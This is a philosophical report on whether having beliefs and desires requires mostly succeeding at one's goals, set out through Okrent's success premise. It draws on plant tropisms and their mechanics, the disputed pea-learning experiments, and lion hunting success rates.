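# Must a system succeed at its goals to have beliefs and desires? The argument and the case of plant tropisms

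## The question and its terms

A seedling on a windowsill grows toward the window, and if someone turns the pot around, the new growth bends back toward the glass. People who say that the seedling wants light and has worked out where it is rarely mean this literally. The case interests philosophers of mind because some of them hold that a system has beliefs and desires, or performs actions, only if its behaviour mostly achieves its goals. This is the success requirement. The seedling meets it, so either the seedling has a very simple belief and desire, or having them requires something besides success, which philosophers then need to identify.

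### Belief, desire and action

In philosophy, the word "belief" covers more than creeds and considered opinions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) defines it as the attitude people have, roughly, whenever they take something to be the case, whether or not they are thinking about it at the time. For example, most adults believe that they have heads. The words after "that" give the belief's content. Desires have contents too, but a desire is not mistaken when its content is false. If there is no tea in the cupboard, Nora is mistaken if she believes there is some, but not if she merely wants some.

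The most widely held theory of desire defines it by action, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives two versions. On the simpler one, an organism desires something if it is disposed to act in ways that bring it about. Critics point out that a woman with a tendency to stutter would then count as desiring to stutter. Many philosophers therefore prefer a refined version, which Michael Smith has worked out in detail, on which an organism desires something if it is disposed to take whatever actions it believes are likely to bring it about. A seedling arguably passes the simpler test, if bending counts as acting, but it cannot pass the refined one unless it already has beliefs.

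Belief depends on desire in much the same way. Someone who believes that it is raining will take an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry and think that umbrellas keep water off. With a different desire, the same belief leads to different behaviour. For this reason philosophers often explain belief and desire together, along with the behaviour they produce. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett calls this arrangement a triangle and says that anything with a mind "does what it thinks will bring about what it wants".

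The formula excludes some systems. Ned Block described a vending machine that sells a Coke for a dime in one state and for a nickel in another, and he called the nickel state a low-level analogue of desiring a nickel. Bennett rejects this because the machine, in that state, does nothing that it "thinks" will bring it a nickel, so it doesn't fit the formula. A thermostat fits better, since one can at least say that it "wants" a warmer room and closes the switch because it "thinks" this will warm the room, though Bennett denies that thermostats really think or want anything.

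In this report, an action is something an agent does because of what it wants and believes. Going to the fridge because one wants milk and thinks there is some there is an action, but sneezing on the way is not. Philosophers also use the word more loosely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of action distinguishes activity that is action only "in some fairly weak sense" from activity directed at a goal the agent adopted after assessing the options. One could call a seedling's bending an action in the weak sense without attributing any desire to the seedling.

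### Ends that nobody has in mind

Behaviour is goal-directed when it occurs because it tends to bring about some end state, whether or not anything represents that state. A jogger's pulse quickens on a hill because a quicker pulse gets more blood to the legs, whether or not the jogger knows this. Calvo, Martín and Symons (2013), in *The emergence of systematicity in minimally cognitive agents*, discuss the heartbeat and the excretion of bile as examples. Both adjust to changing circumstances in ways that reliably suit the agent's goals, but neither counts as "intelligent". Calvo and his colleagues place plant behaviour somewhere between digestion and the mental life of a wolf.

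A thing can respond to its surroundings without having a goal. A puddle responds to a rise in temperature by evaporating. The Brains Blog's *Perceiving Plants* observes that this evaporation has no goal, whereas the goal of phototropism, the bending of plants toward light, is roughly exposure to light. Machines are harder to distinguish from plants. A water wheel turns in order to power a mill, so it has a goal of a kind, but unlike a plant, it does nothing to maintain itself.

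A tropism is growth or turning in which a stimulus sets the direction. For example, a seedling on a windowsill bends toward the light because one side of its stem grows faster than the other. Roots also show a tropism when they grow downward in response to gravity.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines a person as instrumentally rational insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends, so having a goal is not enough. "Suitable" can mean suitable in fact or suitable given her beliefs. Suppose she wants a gin and tonic, mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin, and reaches for the tonic to mix with it. Her plan fits her desire and her belief, but it will not get her a gin and tonic. This report uses the second sense, in which she is rational. Instrumental rationality here means doing what would bring about what one desires if one's beliefs were true.

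So one can require every believer to be rational without requiring it to succeed, as some philosophers do. Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, argues that an agent with beliefs and desires would attempt some of the actions that, according to its beliefs, would tend to satisfy its desires. It need not attempt all of them, since no creature with limited memory and time could. But if it were no more likely to attempt these actions than any others, its beliefs and desires would not help predict what it did. Cherniak adds that it must not attempt too many unsuitable actions either, because a creature that behaved at random would eventually do something that fit any given belief and desire. These requirements concern only what the creature attempts, so one whose beliefs were all false could always meet them and never get what it wanted.

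### What "success is needed" can mean

People mean several different things by the success requirement, and an argument against one version may not apply to the others.

On the constitutive reading, success is part of having beliefs and desires, as staying afloat is part of being able to swim. On the evidential reading, an observer can tell from success that a system has beliefs and desires, as a parent can tell from wet hair that a child has been swimming. The same choice arises over belief on its own. Everyone agrees that acting as though something were so is good evidence of believing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the dispute as being over whether a disposition to act that way is itself the belief or "merely an outward sign of belief". Elizabeth Anscombe remarked that the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get. The word "sign", taken literally, suggests the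 evidential reading, though the action-based theories build a definition on her remark. Okrent (2010) clearly takes the constitutive side in *Teleology, Intentionality and Acting for Reasons*, calling it a "logical requirement" on acting for an end that most of what the agent does over time should succeed.

The difference between the two readings shows in the case of a recently paralysed person, whose beliefs no longer lead to much behaviour, successful or otherwise. If success is only evidence, observers have lost some of their evidence about her mind, and nothing else has changed. A defender of the constitutive reading must also explain why she still has beliefs, and will probably point to her past successes or to what she would do if she recovered.

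That second reply requires only that a system would succeed in suitable conditions, whether or not it actually does. Robert Stalnaker's definition of desire, which Atheist Ethicist's *On Desire 2018. Part 02* (2018) quotes from his book *Inquiry* (1984), is also conditional. To desire something is to have a disposition to behave in ways that would tend to produce it if all of one's beliefs were true. The woman with the petrol counts as desiring a drink under this definition, since she would get one if the bottle held gin. Okrent, by contrast, requires agents to succeed for the most part in their actual environment. Stalnaker's definition is awkward to apply to plants, because if a seedling has no beliefs, there are none to suppose true. A conditional definition for plants would have to specify outward conditions instead, such as ordinary daylight and a pot that nobody keeps turning.

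A success requirement also has to specify what must succeed. I know of no reason to require success of every act, and Okrent does not. He looks at an agent's behaviour over time, and allows that some kinds of thing it does may fail more often than they work. The requirement could also apply to the individual's kind. According to the review of *Rational Animals* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Okrent's book ties an organism's goals to its type, so that a piece of behaviour has a goal because of what organisms of that type typically achieve by behaving in similar ways. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau hold a related view of desires, on which a desire is a state whose biological function is to produce certain actions. A state can have a function that it never performs, just as a bee's sting is for stinging even if the bee has never stung anything.

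Suppose that a cat eats the seedling on its second day, halfway through its first bend. The seedling failed in its only attempt to reach the light, so it also failed over its lifetime. Yet it would have reached the light if the cat had stayed away, and seedlings of its kind usually do. Whether it met the success requirement therefore depends on which version of the requirement is meant.

Finally, the relevant success may be the observer's rather than the system's. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) ties belief to the success of a method of prediction called the intentional stance. An observer treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and expects it to act accordingly. For Dennett, any system whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer in the fullest sense. But a chess player who always falls for the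 same trap is easy to predict and loses every game. The two kinds of success tend to go together, because Dennett's rules start by crediting a system with mostly true beliefs and with desires for things like food and survival, and a rational system with such beliefs and desires will usually do well for itself. Still, evidence of one is not automatically evidence of the other.

### Necessary and sufficient

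The success requirement makes success necessary for having beliefs and desires, but not sufficient. A system could meet the requirement and still have neither, just as a room can contain the oxygen that fire needs without anything burning. A tropism that succeeds while wanting nothing is therefore compatible with the requirement, and counts only against the claim that success is sufficient.

The stronger claim also has problems when applied to people, at least on the conditional reading. Atheist Ethicist reports Graham Oddie's objection to Stalnaker's definition. In the example, a demon plants a chip in a man's brain, and from then on he turns on any radio within reach that he believes he can turn on. He has the disposition that the definition requires, but according to the objection, this does not seem to amount to a desire.

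A creature that had beliefs and desires but never succeeded at its goals would show that success is not necessary for having them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of theories of desire describes a possible example from Galen Strawson. He imagines beings that have no dispositions to act but are disposed to feel pleasure at some things and displeasure at others, and so seem to want the things that would please them. If such beings are possible and do have desires, then desire does not require actual success, at least if we judge each being by its own record, but this leaves open whether the seedling has beliefs or desires.

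The two verdicts are also independent in the other direction. One can deny that plants want anything and keep the success requirement, as Okrent does. He counts plants and wasps among the systems that act for ends but have no beliefs or desires. One could also grant the seedling a minimal kind of desire and agree with Strawson about his motionless beings. But because of the tropism, anyone who accepts the requirement and denies that plants have beliefs and desires must explain what plants lack. Okrent appeals to flexible behaviour in new conditions and the ability to correct mistakes. If a creature could have what plants lack without succeeding at its goals, one might wonder what success contributes to having beliefs and desires.

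Okrent holds that success is necessary but not sufficient for having beliefs and desires. Of the main parties, Dennett attributes them most freely, saying that the intentional stance "even works for plants". Bennett refuses to attribute them where a single mechanism accounts for all the behaviour in question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fred Dretske requires an integrated set of inner representations, acquired partly through learning, and so denies full beliefs to bacteria that steer by internal magnets. *Plants Sense. But Only Animals Perceive* denies even that plants perceive. Strawson separates desire from the disposition to act, and Milligan, in *Whimsical Desires*, argues for separating them further.

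## How a plant tropism works and how reliably it reaches its end

Botanists have worked out most of the steps by which light from a window makes one side of a seedling's stem outgrow the other. They have also measured where the resulting bend stops. These measurements matter for the success requirement because how reliably a seedling reaches its end depends heavily on the conditions in which it grows.

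### From light to a bend

Shoots turn mainly toward blue light. When it comes from one side, air spaces between the stem's cells scatter it, as *Lights, location, action* explains, and the tissue absorbs some of it. Cells on the lit side therefore receive more blue light than cells on the shaded side. The outer membranes of these cells contain phototropins, proteins that blue light activates, so more phototropins are active on the lit side.

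The next steps involve auxin, a hormone that makes shoot cells lengthen. Matton, Oskam and Pierik (2026), in *Plant movements*, describe how uneven phototropin activity repositions the proteins that carry auxin out of cells, so that auxin builds up on the shaded side. There it switches on pumps that make the cell walls more acidic. The acid helps to activate proteins that loosen the walls, and water pressure then stretches the cells from inside. The shaded side lengthens faster than the lit side, and the stem curves toward the light over a few hours. Meroz (2026), in *Physics of Computation and Behavior in Plants*, compares this to a bimetallic strip, which curls when heated because one metal expands more than the other. In roots, auxin slows growth instead, so the same imbalance curves a root the opposite way.

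The stem bends by growing, so only the part that is still growing can bend, and cells that have grown longer stay longer. If someone moves the lamp to the other side after a few days, the young tissue near the top will turn toward it, but the older bend below will remain. The response also varies with the time of day. In experiments cited by Matton and colleagues, seedlings kept without outside time cues responded most strongly around the middle of what would have been their day.

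### The Darwins' seedlings and the auxin model

In 1880 Charles Darwin and his son Francis described experiments on canary grass. A grass seedling comes up inside a sheath called a coleoptile, which bends toward light mostly in its lower part. As *Photoreceptors Regulate Plant Developmental Plasticity through Auxin* recounts, the Darwins covered the tips of some coleoptiles with tinfoil or with glass tubes painted black. The lower part then bent less, regardless of the light falling directly on it. They also scratched a slit in the paint so that weak light reached the tip from one direction, while a bright light shone on the lower part from another. The lower part bent toward the weak light. The Darwins concluded that "some influence is transmitted from the upper to the lower part".

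Peter Boysen-Jensen, Frits Went and others later showed that the influence was a chemical, which they named auxin. Went lit a coleoptile tip from one side, cut it off and stood it on two blocks of agar jelly, so that each block collected what seeped out of one half. According to the teaching site Biology Pages, the block under the shaded half collected almost twice as much auxin as the other. In the Cholodny–Went model, which dates from the 1920s and generalizes from this result, light or gravity causes auxin to move sideways across the organ, and the difference in auxin produces the difference in growth.

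Biologists still accept the core of the model, but they have corrected or complicated several parts of it. Light can also act below the tip, since seedlings of thale cress (*Arabidopsis thaliana*), the standard species in plant genetics, have photoreceptors all along the growing part of the stem (Bastien, Douady and Moulia 2015, *A Unified Model of Shoot Tropism in Plants*). The sideways movement of auxin does not depend on a single carrier. *phot1 Inhibition of ABCB19 Primes Lateral Auxin Fluxes in the Shoot Apex* (2011) identified a carrier that a phototropin inhibits, and *Protein phosphatase PP2C19 controls hypocotyl phototropism* (2024) examined mutants that lack two other carriers, PIN3 and PIN7, and still bend in continuous light.

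The link between the phototropins and the carriers is the least understood step. *Reversible phosphorylation of NPH3/RPT2-like proteins regulates phototropin receptor signaling* (February 2026) describes it as still poorly defined. The role of auxin seems well established. *Diethyl ether anesthesia inhibits phototropic response in Arabidopsis thaliana* (July 2026) reported that ether stops seedlings from bending toward light by disrupting the redistribution of auxin.

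### How a stem straightens up

Gravity affects a shoot in much the same way light does. Some of the shoot's cells contain heavy starch-filled grains, which sink to the lowest side of the cell when the stem leans. Auxin then moves to the lower side of the stem, that side grows faster, and the stem curves upward. Researchers on a project at the CNRS, the French national research centre, grew shoots of four species in a centrifuge and showed that the stem responds to how far it leans, not to how strong gravity is.

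If the stem responded only to its lean, it would have trouble stopping. The tip might reach the vertical while the parts below still leaned, and those parts would go on curving and carry the tip past it. Bastien, Bohr and colleagues (2013), in *Unifying model of shoot gravitropism reveals proprioception as a central feature*, proposed that each part of the stem also responds to its own curvature, by straightening. They called this proprioception, the usual word for an animal's sense of how its own body is positioned. Their equation is

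∂C/∂t = −βA − γC

where

- A is the tilt from the vertical at a given point on the stem, so that A = 0 is upright;
- C is the curvature at that point, meaning how quickly A changes with distance s along the stem from its base (C = ∂A/∂s);
- t is time, so ∂C/∂t is the rate at which the curvature changes;
- β is the stem's sensitivity to tilt;
- γ is its sensitivity to its own curvature.

The first term describes how a leaning part curves toward the vertical, which happens faster the more it leans. The second describes how the part straightens, which happens faster the more curved it is.

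Suppose a stem 10 centimetres long is growing along its whole length, with its base clamped at 30 degrees from the vertical. Let β be 0.2 per centimetre per hour and γ be 0.5 per hour. The stem starts straight, so at first only the tilt affects its bending, and each centimetre gains 0.2 × 30 = 6 degrees of bend per hour. As the stem curves, the second term increasingly opposes the first. At the base, where the tilt stays at 30 degrees, the two terms balance when the curvature reaches 12 degrees per centimetre, because 0.5 × 12 is also 6.

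Bastien, Moulia and colleagues (2012), in *Analytical Solution of the Proprio-Graviceptive equation for shoot gravitropism of plants*, solved the equation exactly. The stem's final shape is

A = Aᵢ e^(−βs/γ)

where Aᵢ is the tilt at the base. In the example, the tilt falls from 30 degrees at the base to 11 degrees at 2.5 centimetres, 4 degrees at 5 centimetres and about half a degree at the tip. Their solution also gives the movement along the way. After about two hours the tip is some 3 degrees past the vertical, and it then comes back. With γ set to zero, the same tip would swing about 12 degrees past the vertical and then about 9 degrees back the other way, and the stem would never settle into a final shape. The curvature at its base would meanwhile keep increasing by 6 degrees per centimetre every hour.

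The outcome depends on one number, B = βL/γ, where L is the length of the growing part. In the example B is 4. Bastien and colleagues compared the model with the movements of shoots from 11 species of flowering plant and found that it explained most of the variation among them. Meroz, who counts 12 genotypes in the same data, puts B between about 0.9 and 9.3. At the lowest value, the tip in the example would stop about 12 degrees short of the vertical, and at the highest it would end up almost exactly upright but overshoot more on the way. The plants fitted this pattern. Wheat coleoptiles, which have a low B, did not overshoot, while the stems of a balsam with a high B swung past the vertical more than once. Flowering snapdragon shoots can overshoot by as much as 60 degrees and take up to 50 hours to return, according to Michigan State University. An observer who checked after eight hours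 could easily conclude that the snapdragon had missed the vertical.

### The seedling and the lamp

The rest of this report uses the example of an upright seedling in a room where the only light is a lamp to its left, level with its tip. The seedling's goal, if it has one, is exposure to light, so it succeeds if it bends far enough for its leaves to catch much more light than they would if it stayed upright. It does not have to point straight at the lamp, and it usually will not, because gravity also affects how it grows.

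Bastien and colleagues extended the posture equation to cover this case. They added a term for light, with its own sensitivity ν, and found that the tip should settle at a compromise angle

A_R = A_P / (1 + M)

where A_P is the direction of the lamp, measured from the vertical, and M = β/ν is the stem's sensitivity to gravity divided by its sensitivity to light. The lamp in the example is at 90 degrees. If gravity and light count equally, M is 1 and the tip settles at 45 degrees. A flat leaf held square to the stem would then catch about 71 percent of the light it would catch facing the lamp, whereas on an upright stem it would be edge-on to the lamp and catch almost none.

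To test the idea, they photographed 12 dark-grown wheat coleoptiles every five minutes for a day, with a blue light shining from the side. The tips ended up pointing between the vertical and the light, as the model predicts. The test was rough because the first leaf broke through the coleoptile after about ten hours and took over the movement. Earlier measurements on oat coleoptiles gave better numbers. In those, M fell as the light got brighter, roughly in proportion to intensity raised to the power −0.4. A lamp ten times as bright would therefore cut M from 1 to about 0.4 and bring the seedling's tip to about 64 degrees.

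When nothing interferes, seedlings grow toward light very reliably. Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Learning by Association in Plants*, grew ten pea seedlings in Y-shaped tubes with a blue light fixed at the end of one arm, and all ten grew into that arm. But the seedling in the example can fail in several ways.

If someone pinned a seedling's stem to a stake, a lamp on its left would still activate more phototropins on that side, and auxin would presumably still gather on the right, but the stem could not curve. A seedling whose stem has stopped growing fails to curve for a similar reason, even though nothing is holding it.

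The light might also be misleading. The coleoptiles with a slit in the paint bent toward a weak light even though a much brighter one shone from another side. Colours could probably cause the same failure. Leaves make good use of red light, but phototropins respond to blue, so a seedling between a small blue lamp on the left and a strong red one on the right would be likely to bend left, toward the poorer source. Calvo Garzón and Keijzer (2011), in *Plants*, retell the story of Philidog, a toy robot built to follow lights, which followed the headlights of a passing car and was run over. They contrast the robot with plants, which combine many signals, but combining signals does not help when the light that activates the phototropins comes from the wrong place.

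Finally, the seedling might be nine times as sensitive to gravity as to light. Its tip would then settle only 9 degrees from the vertical, and its leaf would catch about 16 percent of the light it could. No sharp line separates this failure from the success at 45 degrees, so anyone who counts the seedling's successes has to decide how much light is enough.

### Whether the response is flexible

The equations determine the seedling's movement from the direction of the light and the seedling's tilt and current curvature. Some plant behaviour looks more flexible. Calvo Garzón and Keijzer report that a root that meets a stone grows sideways along it, periodically trying to turn downward again until it gets past. They also point out that this behaviour requires only a simple mechanism. A simple robot will follow a wall if it tends to veer toward the wall and turns away whenever it bumps into it.

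Biologists had a similar argument about animals at the start of the twentieth century. The physiologist Jacques Loeb held that much animal behaviour was tropism in the same sense as a plant's. On his account, a moth flies to a lamp because stronger light on one eye changes the tension of the muscles on one side of its body, turning it until both eyes receive the same amount of light. The zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings replied in *Behavior of the Lower Organisms* (1906) that most of the single-celled creatures he watched did not behave this way. When a paramecium swims into an irritating chemical, it backs up, turns toward one fixed side of its body wherever the chemical is, and sets off again, repeating this process, which Jennings called trial and error, until it gets clear. He also found that *Stentor*, a trumpet-shaped cell that lives attached to pond debris, changes its response if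 an irritation continues, first bending away and eventually letting go and swimming off. Jennings was largely right about these organisms, but Loeb's account fits some insects, which walk in circles if an experimenter covers one of their eyes. The seedling is closer to Loeb's moth than to the paramecium, since a difference between its two sides sets the direction of the bend without trial and error.

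Learning would be a clearer departure from the equations, because a seedling's growth would depend on what had happened to it earlier as well as on its present shape and surroundings. Since the 1960s, experimenters have looked for associative learning in plants, the kind Pavlov's dogs showed when they came to salivate at a sound that had regularly come before food. According to a review cited in *Debunking a myth*, the older studies had mixed results, and nobody had replicated any of the positive ones.

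Gagliano and colleagues reported in 2016 that peas could learn to associate a fan with light. They put 45 seedlings into Y-shaped tubes in the dark and trained them in three sessions a day for three days. In each session a small fan blew down one arm for 90 minutes, and an hour after it started, a blue light came on for an hour. The light was in the same arm as the fan for some seedlings and in the other arm for the rest. The experimenters kept switching the arms, so that only the fan predicted where the light would appear. On the fourth day, when the seedlings were about to reach the fork, 26 of them got the fan without the light. The fan was always placed so that, going by the training, the light would appear in the arm that had not been lit last. The other 19 seedlings stayed in the dark with no fan.

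All 19 undisturbed seedlings grew into the arm where the light had last shone. Among the seedlings with the fan, 8 of 13 in the first group (62 percent) and 9 of 13 in the second (69 percent) grew into the arm that the fan predicted. In a second experiment, 61 percent of seedlings trained during their usual daytime did so, compared with 47 percent of those trained partly outside it and 20 percent of those trained entirely outside it.

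These results depend on the comparison with the undisturbed seedlings. Taken alone, 17 out of 26 is not far from chance, since 26 coin tosses give a split at least that uneven about one time in six. The result was striking because without the fan every seedling went the other way. But if the fan only disrupted the seedlings' tendency to grow toward the last light, they would scatter between the two arms, and the numbers would look much the same.

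Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, repeated the experiment with more plants. The scorer had no other role in the study and worked while the experimenter was in a separate room. In the original study, the two experimenters did the scoring themselves. About 40 percent of the plants grew too fast or too slowly to count, which left 203 in the four main groups. Seedlings that got the fan on the last day did not differ significantly from those that didn't, whether the light had been in the same arm as the fan during training (p = 0.335) or in the other arm (p = 0.387).

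Markel also found that the undisturbed seedlings had only a slight tendency to grow toward the last light. This weakens the original claim, because the argument for it relied on that tendency being strong. As Markel acknowledges, it also makes the replication a less sensitive test, because learning is harder to detect in plants that would otherwise grow almost at random. In the original study, all 29 undisturbed seedlings, including the daytime group of the second experiment, had followed the last light. That would be very unlikely if the tendency were slight, so something must have differed between the two studies. Markel used different lamps and fans, and a different variety of pea because the original one was unavailable. The fans cannot be the whole explanation, since one group of Markel's seedlings never had a fan and still showed no significant preference for the arm lit last.

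The original team, Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2020), replied in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'* that Markel's protocol was unsuitable for testing associative learning. Markel (2020), in *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning'*, compared the two set-ups and argued that their differences could not explain the failure. The exchange did not settle the matter, and writers still cite the original result. In 2024, *Vegetal memory through the lens of transcriptomic changes* presented it as a demonstration that peas can use what they have learned.

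*Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution*, a review from September 2026, suggests that disputes about plant intelligence are less about the evidence than about how to interpret it. This is true of its main example, the electrical signals that spread through a wounded plant. Nobody doubts that the signals exist, but some people describe them as cognition and others as physiology. The dispute about the peas is different, because the two sides disagree about whether the effect exists. On the present evidence, it would be unwise to conclude that the seedling beside the lamp can learn.

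## The argument that nothing has ends unless it mostly succeeds

Mark Okrent's argument for the success requirement begins by comparing a lion with an iron bar. He develops the argument in his book *Rational Animals* (2007) and gives a shorter version in *Teleology, Intentionality and Acting for Reasons*. He wants to explain how anything comes to have states with contents, such as beliefs and desires, and he holds that these states depend on goal-directed behaviour. He also holds that goal-directed behaviour does not depend on beliefs and desires, because an organism can act for an end without representing it.

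### The lion and the iron bar

Most people would say that a lion perceives her surroundings and that an iron bar does not, but it is hard to say why. Perceiving can't simply be responding differently to different conditions, because the bar does that too, and more dependably than the lion. The bar rusts whenever there is water vapour around it, whereas a lion near a buffalo may crouch, move downwind, or do nothing because she is sleepy, has eaten or is facing a whole herd.

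Okrent's explanation is that the lion's responses serve an end. When she hunts, she moves in ways that keep the buffalo from noticing her, which makes her more likely to eat it. The bar has no end that rusting serves. A response therefore counts as perception only if responding in that way helps to bring about some end of the thing that responds.

The lion's behaviour depends partly on what she wants. Unlike a healthy heart, which always pumps blood, a healthy lion hunts only some of the time, so something about her must change when she starts. Okrent calls this her desire to catch a buffalo. Her behaviour also depends on what she perceives. If she perceives that the buffalo is upwind of her and sees high grass, she will crouch in it. If she perceives that the buffalo is downwind and has not noticed her, she may start to circle around it. The buffalo's actual position cannot explain these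 movements by itself, because she sometimes misjudges it and moves according to where she thinks the buffalo is.

### The argument in steps

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A thing perceives something only if its responses to it serve an end.
2. A thing has desires only if it acts for ends, because a desire is a state that helps to explain why its owner acts for the ends it does.
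3. A thing acts for ends only if most of what it does over time achieves its proximate goal, meaning the immediate result that the act is for, such as getting out of the buffalo's sight.
4. So nothing has perceptions or desires unless most of what it does over time achieves its proximate goal.

In *Rational Animals*, Okrent extends the argument to beliefs. He says that a belief's content is the condition under which the action it helps to explain would succeed. If he is right, beliefs also depend on acting for ends.

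The conclusion follows from the premises, but the second premise is stronger than the reason given for it. A fire extinguisher is a device for putting out fires, though most never put one out. Similarly, a desire might be a state that would explain its owner's acts if there were any to explain. This account would fit the recently paralysed person, whose desires no longer lead to much behaviour. Okrent needs the stronger claim that a thing with desires actually acts.

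The rest of this section is mainly about the third premise, which I will call the success premise. Under this premise, single acts can fail, and some kinds of act can fail more often than they succeed. An act can even make its goal less likely, as when a lion charges too early and scares off a buffalo she could have caught by waiting. The premise also applies to plants, since Okrent counts them among the things that act for ends.

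### Two principles of charity

Okrent calls the success premise "the original principle of charity". The name comes from the philosophy of language, particularly Donald Davidson's account of how people understand one another. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, describe the problem that Davidson's principle solves. An interpreter can't work out what a sentence means without knowing what the speaker believes, and vice versa. Davidson therefore has the interpreter assume that, other things being equal, the speaker's beliefs are mostly true.

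Suppose a visitor who knows no German hears a neighbour say "Es regnet" whenever it rains. If the visitor assumes that the neighbour is usually right about the weather, the sentence probably means that it is raining. If the neighbour might just as easily be wrong, the sentence could equally mean that the sun is out. Davidson later called "charity" a misnomer for this assumption, because he thought nobody could understand anyone without it, so making it is not a kindness to the speaker.

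Okrent thinks that something like Davidson's principle follows from the success premise. An agent's actions depend on how it perceives its surroundings, and most of them succeed, so he concludes that most of its perceptions are accurate. He also argues that because an agent mostly gets what it needs to stay alive, it must mostly want the things that an agent of its kind has reason to want.

The step from successful acts to accurate perceptions is doubtful. Imagine a rabbit that runs for its burrow whenever it hears a rustle. It nearly always gets there, but the rustle is usually the wind. If the rabbit perceives each rustle as a fox, most of these perceptions are false even though most of its runs succeed. Okrent could say that the rabbit perceives only that there might be a fox, which is usually true. But unless he has an independent reason for choosing that content, he is choosing it because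 it makes the rabbit right. He would then be applying Davidson's principle instead of deriving it from the success premise.

The two principles also apply to different creatures. Davidson's is about speakers, and Okrent lists him among the philosophers who argue that creatures without language have no beliefs or desires of their own. Following Kant, these philosophers hold that acting for a reason means acting because one accepts a rule. They add that a creature must be able to state a rule to accept it.

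Okrent replies that this would lead to a regress. Any rule can be applied in more than one way, so an agent who needed to state a rule to act for a reason would need another rule for applying the first, and so on. At some point the agent must follow a rule without stating it. Robert Brandom, a philosopher in the Kantian tradition, suggests that a community can create unstated rules by treating some acts as correct and others as incorrect. Okrent asks how the community could do this without rewards and punishments, and argues that a reward has to give someone what they want or need.

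If a reward were instead anything that makes people repeat what they did, then whatever people did after their training would be what the community had trained them to do, including things it went on to punish, and nobody could break a rule. Okrent concludes that only creatures that already act for ends can have rules or language. If this is right, beings who act on principle must also have ends, and the success premise applies to them too. However, the argument is about how a community could come to have rules, and it does not directly show that each speaker who later joins the community must mostly succeed.

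### Counting a lion's successes

Lions are an awkward example for Okrent because a lion chasing a gazelle usually fails to catch it, as Babcock and McShea (2023) point out in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*. They also say that acorns aim at becoming mature oaks, although squirrels eat the vast majority. In their view, words like "try" and "aim" are appropriate because failure is possible, and lions would have no need to try if they always caught gazelles.

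Hayward, Hayward and colleagues (2011), in *Do Lions Panthera leo Actively Select Prey*, measured how often lions' hunts succeeded in Addo Elephant National Park in South Africa, where six lions had recently arrived from the Kalahari. Over two years, the researchers made 16 continuous observations of up to 96 hours each. The lions made a kill in 11.5 percent of buffalo hunts, 10.5 percent of kudu hunts and 16.1 percent of warthog hunts. Some of the prey was new to these lions, but the researchers say that lions elsewhere have similar success rates.

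These figures do not refute the success premise, since the premise is about proximate goals and a hunt involves many acts. But whether the lions satisfy the premise depends on how one counts those acts. Hayward and colleagues describe a full hunt as paying close attention to an animal, stalking it and then charging. Suppose the lions hunt buffalo 200 times and each hunt consists of these three acts, for 600 acts in total. At the rate seen in Addo, 23 of the hunts end in a kill.

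If every failed hunt goes wrong only at the charge, 423 of the 600 acts succeed, which is just over 70 percent. If instead the buffalo notices the lion during the stalk in every failed hunt, both the stalk and the charge fail. Then only 246 acts succeed, or 41 percent, and the lions are no longer mostly successful. But if each stalk in these same hunts is counted as 20 separate paces, and only the last pace of a failed stalk gives the lion away, 4,046 of the 4,400 acts succeed, which is 92 percent. The second and third counts differ only in how they divide the stalk into acts.

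The success premise therefore needs a rule for counting acts. Okrent could count each small act separately and include the walking, drinking and lying down that lions do between hunts. The lions would then easily count as mostly successful, but so would almost anything that can move its limbs. A man who failed at every ambition would still be mostly successful because he could tie his shoes and get a spoon to his mouth. Counting this way makes the premise much more plausible, but it then rules out only creatures that fail at small things as well as large ones.

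### Whether goals need a successful system

Okrent supports the success premise partly by claiming that goals are holistic, meaning that nothing can have just one goal. In *Rational Animals* he compares them to the natural numbers. The number 6 could not exist without other numbers, and it has to come after 5 and before 7. A goal likewise needs other goals that are related to it in the right ways. The lion crouches in order to hide, hides in order to catch the buffalo, and catches it in order to eat. Eating is part of what keeps a lion alive. Okrent calls an end like this a natural end, meaning one that an organism has because of the kind of living thing it is. He holds that "there are no desires without natural ends".

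His definition of acting for a goal brings these relations together. A lion crouches for the sake of hiding only if

- she belongs to a kind of organism that has some natural end;
- organisms of that kind typically reach that end by first hiding, which they do by acting in ways similar to crouching;
- she crouches because she is at the stage of the process where lions typically hide.

This explains why success seems relevant. If crouching had never helped any lion to hide, and hiding had never helped any lion to eat, there would be little reason to say that a lion crouched to hide rather than to rest her legs. But this does not mean that most of her acts have to succeed. The lions of Addo get food from only about one in nine buffalo hunts, and that is often enough for us to understand what the hunting is for.

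The definition also concerns what lions typically do, not what this particular lion does, as the success premise does. By the definition, a cub that fails at nearly everything and dies young can still crouch in order to hide, but by the success premise it never acted for an end. Okrent could avoid the conflict by applying the success premise to kinds instead of individuals. But acorns do not typically become oaks, which would be a problem if becoming an oak is their natural end. He would have to count smaller successes instead, such as a root reaching water.

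### Whether persistent failure is impossible or only fatal

Okrent's other argument for the success premise is that "the price of persistent failure is death", and death ends the attempt to succeed. This is true of most wild animals, but it seems to support a weaker conclusion than his. A restaurant that keeps losing money will eventually close, but it is still a restaurant until then. It follows only that there won't be many old restaurants that have always lost money. Similarly, a lion that starves because all her hunts fail was presumably trying to catch something in each of them. Her death explains why we rarely meet lions like her.

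Okrent can reply that the premise is about what an agent does over time, so a lion that hunted well for years still counts as mostly successful during her last bad month. This reply works for an old lion but not for a young one that has failed from the start.

The threat of death also doesn't show that an animal must succeed more than half the time. An animal only has to succeed often enough to stay alive, and how often that is depends on how much it gains from each success. A lion can live on a low success rate because a buffalo is a large meal, but a bird that eats seeds one at a time would starve if it missed eight out of nine.

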